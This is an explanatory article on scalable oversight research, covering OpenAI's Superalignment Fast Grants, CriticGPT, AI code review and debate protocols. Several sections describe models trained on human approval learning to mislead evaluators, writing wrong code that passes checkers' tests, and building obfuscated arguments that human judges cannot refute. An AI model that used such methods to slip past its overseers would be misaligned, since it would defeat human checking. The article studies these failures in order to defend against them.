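# Scalable Oversight in OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

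## The 2023 call for proposals and the problem it addressed

In December 2023, OpenAI opened the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million research funding program, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The grants were for academic labs, nonprofits, individual researchers and graduate students outside OpenAI. The program funded research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and in particular on aligning systems much smarter than the people in charge of them. One of OpenAI's stated priorities was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not reliably judge alone.

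Why anyone would need that help has to do with how developers train language models in the first place.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It usually gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) matches the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because human time is expensive and software can score far more answers than any team of raters.

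Truth appears nowhere in that formula. If raters prefer correct answers, the reward model learns to score correctness, more or less. If they prefer answers that look correct, it learns that instead, and the language model follows. The announcement of the call, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, has an example of where human judgment gives out: a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and nobody can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. A rater could still click "approve", but the click wouldn't mean much. (Answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, don't need this kind of help.)

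There is some evidence that the problem starts well below superhuman level. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with RLHF and had people check outputs from before and after the training. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. The other model wrote programs, which ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each to check and could run their own tests on.

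For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of this task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too little data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This approximated their evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly written only a couple of easy tests.

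| Setting | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs from after RLHF, so the evaluators weren't making less effort. The incorrect programs had become harder to read and tended to pass the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed scoring was the cause.

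The story numbers deserve much less weight, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. According to their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), while the average story runs to about 5,000, so the model usually had no way to know the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. This left the model little to learn except bluffing, and in a re-run it came to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose together with the reward.

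This is a partial refutation, because they re-ran one of the three settings and never repeated the human study. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy fell but the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common outside the richest labs, and that hurried human judges can't check a long article either. Their own evaluators had the article, though, which weakens the second point.

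The programming result is the main finding that holds up. Truncation affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions there, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept in general that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. So Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to get past human checkers when its training signal is as shallow as the checkers' own habits. We can't tell from their results how often ordinary RLHF does this.

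### Judging with help

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The supervision could be a label, a reward or a written critique. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes between using it to replace or extend the training signal in RLHF and using it to detect false statements by a finished model.

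Either way, the idea assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This holds for Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes a minute and solving it takes much longer. It holds less reliably for code. Anybody can run a failing input to prove a program wrong, but finding that input for a million-line program, or becoming confident that none exists, might take longer than writing the program did. It is therefore more useful to assume only that judging stays manageable once something else has done the searching. Critique models such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, debate between AI systems, and recursive reward modeling each try to do that searching.

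Testing any of these is difficult because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether the help worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results. Cotra's example was whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a doctor or opening a medical text. The non-experts stand in for all of humanity at some later date, when even experts may be unable to check a model's answers.

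Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version. Participants had basic help, a chat window connected to a 52-billion-parameter assistant that made frequent mistakes. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional exams, and from QuALITY, a set of long stories that Wen and colleagues later used. For QuALITY they had five minutes, too little time to read the story.

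On MMLU, people working alone and the model alone each got 57% right, though the best prompting raised the model's score to 66%. People using the model got 75%. On QuALITY, people alone got 49%, the model at its best got 67%, and people using the model got 77%. Pooling the assisted participants' votes raised the scores to 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY, still below published estimates for experts (90% and about 94%).

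The participants did this by testing the assistant's answers. They asked it for a quotation from the story and looked it up, or they cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question to see whether its answers were consistent. They also learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. Each task had five participants, and the analysis dropped one from each because they did too well alone (84% and 89%). The sandwiching design requires people who know less than the model, but this exclusion also removed the people whom the assistant was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which no real overseer of a superhuman system would, and the assistant was not deliberately deceptive. The most worrying result was the participants' overconfidence. When their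 pooled vote reached the maximum of 99% certainty, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. People who don't realize they might be wrong are less likely to look for more help.

### The terms of the call

Scalable oversight was already part of OpenAI's own plans. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike gave the deadline as "by mid-2027" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

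The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI system that could do alignment research, and then to run it at enormous scale. Scalable oversight was part of the first step and would provide a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Alignment research is one of those tasks, so the team needed oversight to work before it could trust the system to do the rest of the research. This difficulty remains. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure will concentrate an automated researcher's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that systems with shared weights and data may make the same mistakes. It lists scalable oversight as one of two leading candidate solutions, along with generalization from tasks that people can supervise.

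The call for outside proposals followed five months later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the team, announced it on 14 December 2023. He thanked Schmidt for the support in his own notice, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, on For Our Posterity. On scalable oversight, OpenAI asked how AI systems could "assist humans in evaluating the outputs of other AI systems on complex tasks". The other priorities were weak-to-strong generalization (what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor), interpretability (how a model works internally), and a mix of other topics, including honesty, adversarial robustness and evaluations.

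Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no background in alignment. OpenAI accepted applications until 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks of that date.

How much each funder contributed is less clear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. According to a note on the OpenAI talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, more than $2 million originally meant for prizes went into the grants instead.

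### Grantees and aftermath

The best figures on the outcome come from the University of Virginia, the employer of Yu Meng, a computer scientist who won $200,000. The university said that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or about 1.9%. If the whole $10 million went to those 50, the average award was also $200,000, close to the bottom of the advertised range.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of recipients, so their names appear one at a time in the acknowledgements of papers. Often these papers have little to do with oversight, such as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), in which one contributor thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) is more relevant because it tests whether language models can replace people in evaluating language tasks. A Superalignment Fellowship partly supported one of its authors.

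The clearest example of a grantee working on oversight is *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), who acknowledge the Fast Grants. They applied to models the assumption that judging is easier than producing. They trained a reward model on competition mathematics problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, then had it score attempted solutions at every level, including the harder problems for which it had seen no human supervision. Using these scores to choose among 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test. Simple majority voting over 256 attempts, by models of the same size trained on the same easy levels, reached at most 46.0%. The sample sizes differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the reward model clearly remained useful on problems harder than those it was trained on.

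It is unclear how far this result applies to overseeing superhuman systems, because the problems were hard for the model but people already had the answers. Sun and colleagues also point out that their method tries to do without human judgment on the hard tasks rather than strengthen it. The paper came out in March 2024, within weeks of the application deadline, so the grant probably paid for little of the original work.

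In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Not much had yet come of the team's call for proposals.

OpenAI has since funded outside alignment research again, this time as one of several funders of a government-run program. The UK AI Security Institute launched the program, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since named its first 60 grantees and added £12 million, for a total of £27 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave $7.5 million of this, about £5.6 million, and lists scalable oversight among the subjects of the first round. Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropies, is also a backer. In explaining its contribution, OpenAI cited the institute's experience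 of running research funding programs and the large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed.

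## Critique models: AI systems that point out errors

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. A person still decides whether the answer is good enough, but starts from specific criticisms, such as "this line crashes when the list is empty". Using a critic is the simplest of the proposed ways to help human judges, and companies already use a version of it every day.

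### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI had a working critique model a year and a half before the call for proposals. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The models learned only by imitating critiques that people had written. The team then asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model to consult.

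Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws, but somebody who sees eight critiques may simply accept some bad ones. To check for this, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw, and later asked these writers whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so labelers weren't just accepting bad ones. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most.

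Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognize flaws that it doesn't put into words. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model as a classifier and selected the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers selected the answer with the less serious criticism. If the classifier method selects better answers than the critique method, the model is probably responding to problems that it leaves out of its critiques.

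This was the case for summaries, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models got larger. Four artificial tasks gave mixed results. Logic puzzles showed a similar gap, but on addition and reading-comprehension questions the critiques did better than the classifier. The gap for summaries may also be partly an illusion because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a classifier could recognize a careless labeler's writing style and mark the answer down without detecting any particular flaw. But if even part of the gap is real, a person who relies on critiques will never hear about some of the problems the model can detect.

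### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The next step was to try critics on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4-family model. They were OpenAI's scalable oversight team, not grantees, and published the paper in June 2024, a month after the company disbanded the Superalignment team. They trained CriticGPT with RLHF, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT, except that people rated critiques instead of answers.

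This creates an obvious problem. A rater who can't find the bugs in a program can't tell whether a critique has missed one either. The team therefore planted the bugs:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, edits subtle bugs into it, and describes each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also run an existing critic on the code and try to make each bug subtle enough that the critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
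2. Critic models write several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractor ranks three of these critiques together with their own description of the bugs. They also mark whether each critique caught the planted bugs, missed other serious problems, nitpicked or invented a problem.
4. The rest is ordinary RLHF: a reward model learns the overall rankings, and the critic trains against it.

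Training a critic on human approval rewards it for sounding right, as it does any other model. The planted bug reduces this problem, because the rater knows about at least one real error and can check whether the critique mentions it. Two raters agreed on which critique was better much more often when they had such a reference bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, at least in the team's automated tests. However, CriticGPT specialized in the sorts of bugs that people think to insert, and learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

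### Missed bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and reported more bugs that didn't exist. A critic that flagged everything would catch almost every bug but be useless. Reinforcement learning alone produced a critic whose claims were more often right but that missed more bugs. To control this trade-off, the team added a search that runs whenever the critic writes a critique.

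Each comment by CriticGPT begins with a quoted piece of the code. The search forces the critic to open a quotation, so that it has to pick something to comment on, and samples four continuations. The reward model scores these and the search keeps the best two. It then forces a new quotation after each of the two and samples four continuations again, which gives eight new candidates, and once more keeps the best two. There are four rounds. The first produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, so the total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

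reward model score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages).

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and has three comments, while another scores 1.4 and has five. With a bonus of 0.2 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, by 2.6 to 2.4. With a bonus of 0.4, the longer one ranks higher, by 3.4 to 3.2. By changing the bonus, the developers can choose how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more bugs, without retraining anything. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training other models. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of ratings at every setting and train on each, which they considered too expensive.

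### What CriticGPT caught

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. The 63% figure is more informative because the planted bugs closely resembled the critic's training data. However, the test set wasn't a fair sample of ChatGPT's errors, since it contained only those a human rater had already noticed, which are easier to find than the ones that matter most here. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review, but they often wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library in question.

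The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that poorly only 6% of the time.

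The critic had selected the first group of answers as suspicious, so we can't conclude from comparing the two groups that it made people four times as good at finding errors. Some reviewers may also have been too willing to believe the critic. Even so, 24% is a lot of bad answers to find in data that had passed as perfect, though about three-quarters of the flags didn't lead to a serious correction.

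In the human-machine teams, contractors started with a review containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raters preferred the teams' reviews to unassisted ones 60% of the time. The teams' reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, and the contractors helped mostly by removing false alarms. The teams reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did, though still more than unassisted people. At a given rate of false alarms, the teams caught more real problems than CriticGPT did at any of its settings.

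These results have several limitations. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread over many lines. They described the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as "still quite high". They also never trained a model on ratings that people made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs produces better ratings, and that better ratings produce a better model. These assumptions could fail if the critic has consistent blind spots, which would add consistent errors to the data.

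An experiment in the paper's appendix tested human verdicts more directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The team suspects this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The experiment used an early critic without the search, so the result is weak evidence against critics in general. But if the imbalance in attempts is the cause, it is a serious problem for overseeing stronger models, which may use far more computation to produce an answer than anyone uses to check it.

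McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between recognizing and explaining errors by training classifiers to detect altered code. The classifiers predicted the critics' performance poorly. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The size of the gap for code therefore remained unknown.

### Making the answer easier to check

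Another OpenAI team, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), worked on the answers instead of the critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they first trained a model only to get grade-school math problems right. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

The team then trained the model in a game against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model is rewarded when the verifier accepts its solutions, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier also trains on the solutions from earlier rounds. Although people were not involved in this training, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over the rounds.

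The readable model solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are missing when humans can't judge the output. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tax by leaving the problem-solving model as it is and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Accuracy didn't fall, but the approach hasn't yet been properly tested with human readers.

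### Code review in production

OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer as building on CriticGPT, which was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and OpenAI found that these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

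OpenAI deliberately accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Its rule is to make the comments with the highest expected benefit:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth making when its probability of being correct is above (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time needed to check it, and F is the additional time a false alarm wastes. If a bug would waste an hour later on, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten, the threshold is 15/70, or about 21%. For a typo that would waste only two minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should not comment even when it is certain.

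The balance is different when OpenAI trains models to write code. Automated checks can be oversensitive in training because no developer has to read the false alarms, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for training and for developers. So the question the CriticGPT team left open probably has no single answer.

Authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of reactions to its comments on them were positive.

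None of these figures is an error rate, because authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and Codex often helps them make the change. The figures also don't count the bugs that the reviewer missed. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs, it found many of them using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. As they reduced its computing budget, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may well share some blind spots.

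Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports an even lower rate of complaints. Its code reviewer runs several AI agents in parallel to look for bugs, then tries to verify what they find. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The 1% figure is probably best read as a lower bound on false alarms, because it comes from the launch announcement of a paid product and engineers can ignore a finding they disagree with instead of marking it incorrect.

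Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective test in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs in the test, so catching a third is a real gain, though the AI reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

The human role is also shrinking. The launch announcement left code approval to people. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes reserving human review for regulated or truly critical code. Claude can approve some of the rest, and people check a sample of its approvals, weighted toward risky changes. To make this safer, the reviewing agents must write a proof that each finding is valid, and security staff try to sneak malicious changes past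 new agents before trusting them. But for most of the code Claude approves, people now oversee the AI reviewer instead of judging the code themselves.

### Whether people judge better with help

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether people reach the right verdict more often with AI help, because production figures can't settle that. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people and an AI fact-checker mark 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or not. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

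The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output and compared them with a group that had no help. Only search results and quotations from web pages, shown without any verdict, clearly raised accuracy on those 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and the pooled votes of people who saw quotations decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, better than either alone.

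In a later round, raters with more practice did well enough that the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem on a wider range of tasks, including detecting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the majority view of three people on each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave some raters three possible answers with short reasons. Others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into parts, many already filled in.

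| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – |
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts (Gemini) | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, and correcting errors is a human overseer's main job. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop in corrections. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI answers, also stresses that it is hard to help judges who know the AI is usually right.

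None of these experiments tested a critic like CriticGPT. A critique combines both kinds of help: a quoted line that the person can check and a claim that the line is wrong. If Jain and colleagues' results also hold for critiques, the quotation should help and the claim could mislead, particularly when the person has no quick way to test it.

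## Debate: AI systems arguing before a judge

In debate, the side that a critic attacks can answer. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each earns a reward if the judge rules in its favor. The judge needs to understand only the point on which the two sides end up disagreeing, rather than the whole question.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend an assigned position, so both may give the same answer. The debates mainly serve to train a model. After training, its developers can ask it a question and use its first answer without a debate.

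"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for any answer is a very large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debaters follow only one branch because each attacks whatever seems weakest in the other's last statement. The judge therefore never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Alice does best to open with an answer that has no flaws if she expects Bob to find any that exist.

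A debate can settle a large question by following one branch of the argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). The judge can check whether one number is prime, but not a trillion of them. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can expose the false total by testing whether that number is prime.

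Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks one side's finished answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. However, the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy for human judges, not a prediction. The proposal also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim they leave to experiments.

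"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with a simple experiment. A program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the program sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. In that version, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the figure was 74.4%. The result is promising, but these debaters could only reveal real pixels, while debaters who use words can claim almost anything.

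### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he knows every count, but real debaters have limited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

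Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, so both debaters know it has some. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but to identify the false one at every further split, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, which can be infeasible at this size. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about any long, honest proof. All of the honest argument's steps are correct, but so are almost all of the dishonest argument's, so checking a few steps may not show the judge which argument is honest.

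Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard. But as far as they could tell, similar arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying, and they found no reliable way to distinguish these from honest ones. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find its flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

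Jan Leike of the Superalignment team replied in 2023 that there had never been good reason to think debate and related methods would scale indefinitely, but that he didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks his team cared about most, namely alignment research. The two positions are compatible, because Barnes and Christiano were asking whether debate can bring out everything a model knows, while Leike needed it to work only for models at roughly human level. But if his forecast is wrong, a judge would get little warning, because obfuscated arguments look like honest ones.

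### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

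Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Under the old rules, Bob had to find it. Now he can assign each subclaim a probability of 99%. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000. Alice can win only by showing where Bob's estimates are wrong, and she doesn't know which subclaim is false.

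This makes the debate harder for an honest Alice. Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim, and if her conclusion needs all of them to be true, the small doubts add up to a large one. The protocol therefore works for her only if she can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

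Suppose 40 out of 60 studies show that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If we choose those ten at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being flawed and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ = 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions. By contrast, a proof with 60 steps that must all be right has ρ = 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) when her argument is d levels deep. With two levels, the guaranteed minimum is 1/64 for the studies and 1/216,000 for the proof, which is far too small to be much use as a training signal.

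Stability affects only whether true arguments succeed. An honest Bob can beat false arguments on average, stable or not, using computing power comparable to Alice's. So when the protocol fails, it rejects something true, which is safer than accepting something false. This could still be a serious problem in mathematics and software, where a single error often ruins a whole proof or program. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply many overlapping tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

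The theory is also far from practice. In the proof, the limit on Bob's workload grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so even ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models. They matched the rewards to the theory, but describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

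### Whether people judge better after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments around the time of the grants. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only the human debaters' arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024), who also hid the text, found gains with AI debaters, and larger gains when those debaters were more persuasive. In both studies, debate may have helped partly by giving the judge missing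 evidence. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Carro and colleagues' own study used topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), rather than hiding information from participants. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

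Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is good evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers, but weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen even if debate had only made people unsure. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each.

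The evidence that the benefit transfers to related questions is weaker still. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the rise was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues infer transfer partly from how close 58.4% is to 57.6%, but the margin of error on that difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is about equally consistent with transfer and no transfer.

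Pooling several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy further, to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate gave no further improvement.

The results varied among model judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not quite a significant change), and fell from 72% to 48% for a small Gemma model from Google. Carro and colleagues suggest that the better models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to gain, while the small ones were too weak to evaluate the arguments.

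### When debate helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. In debate, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model either agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver defended its own work and there was no critic.

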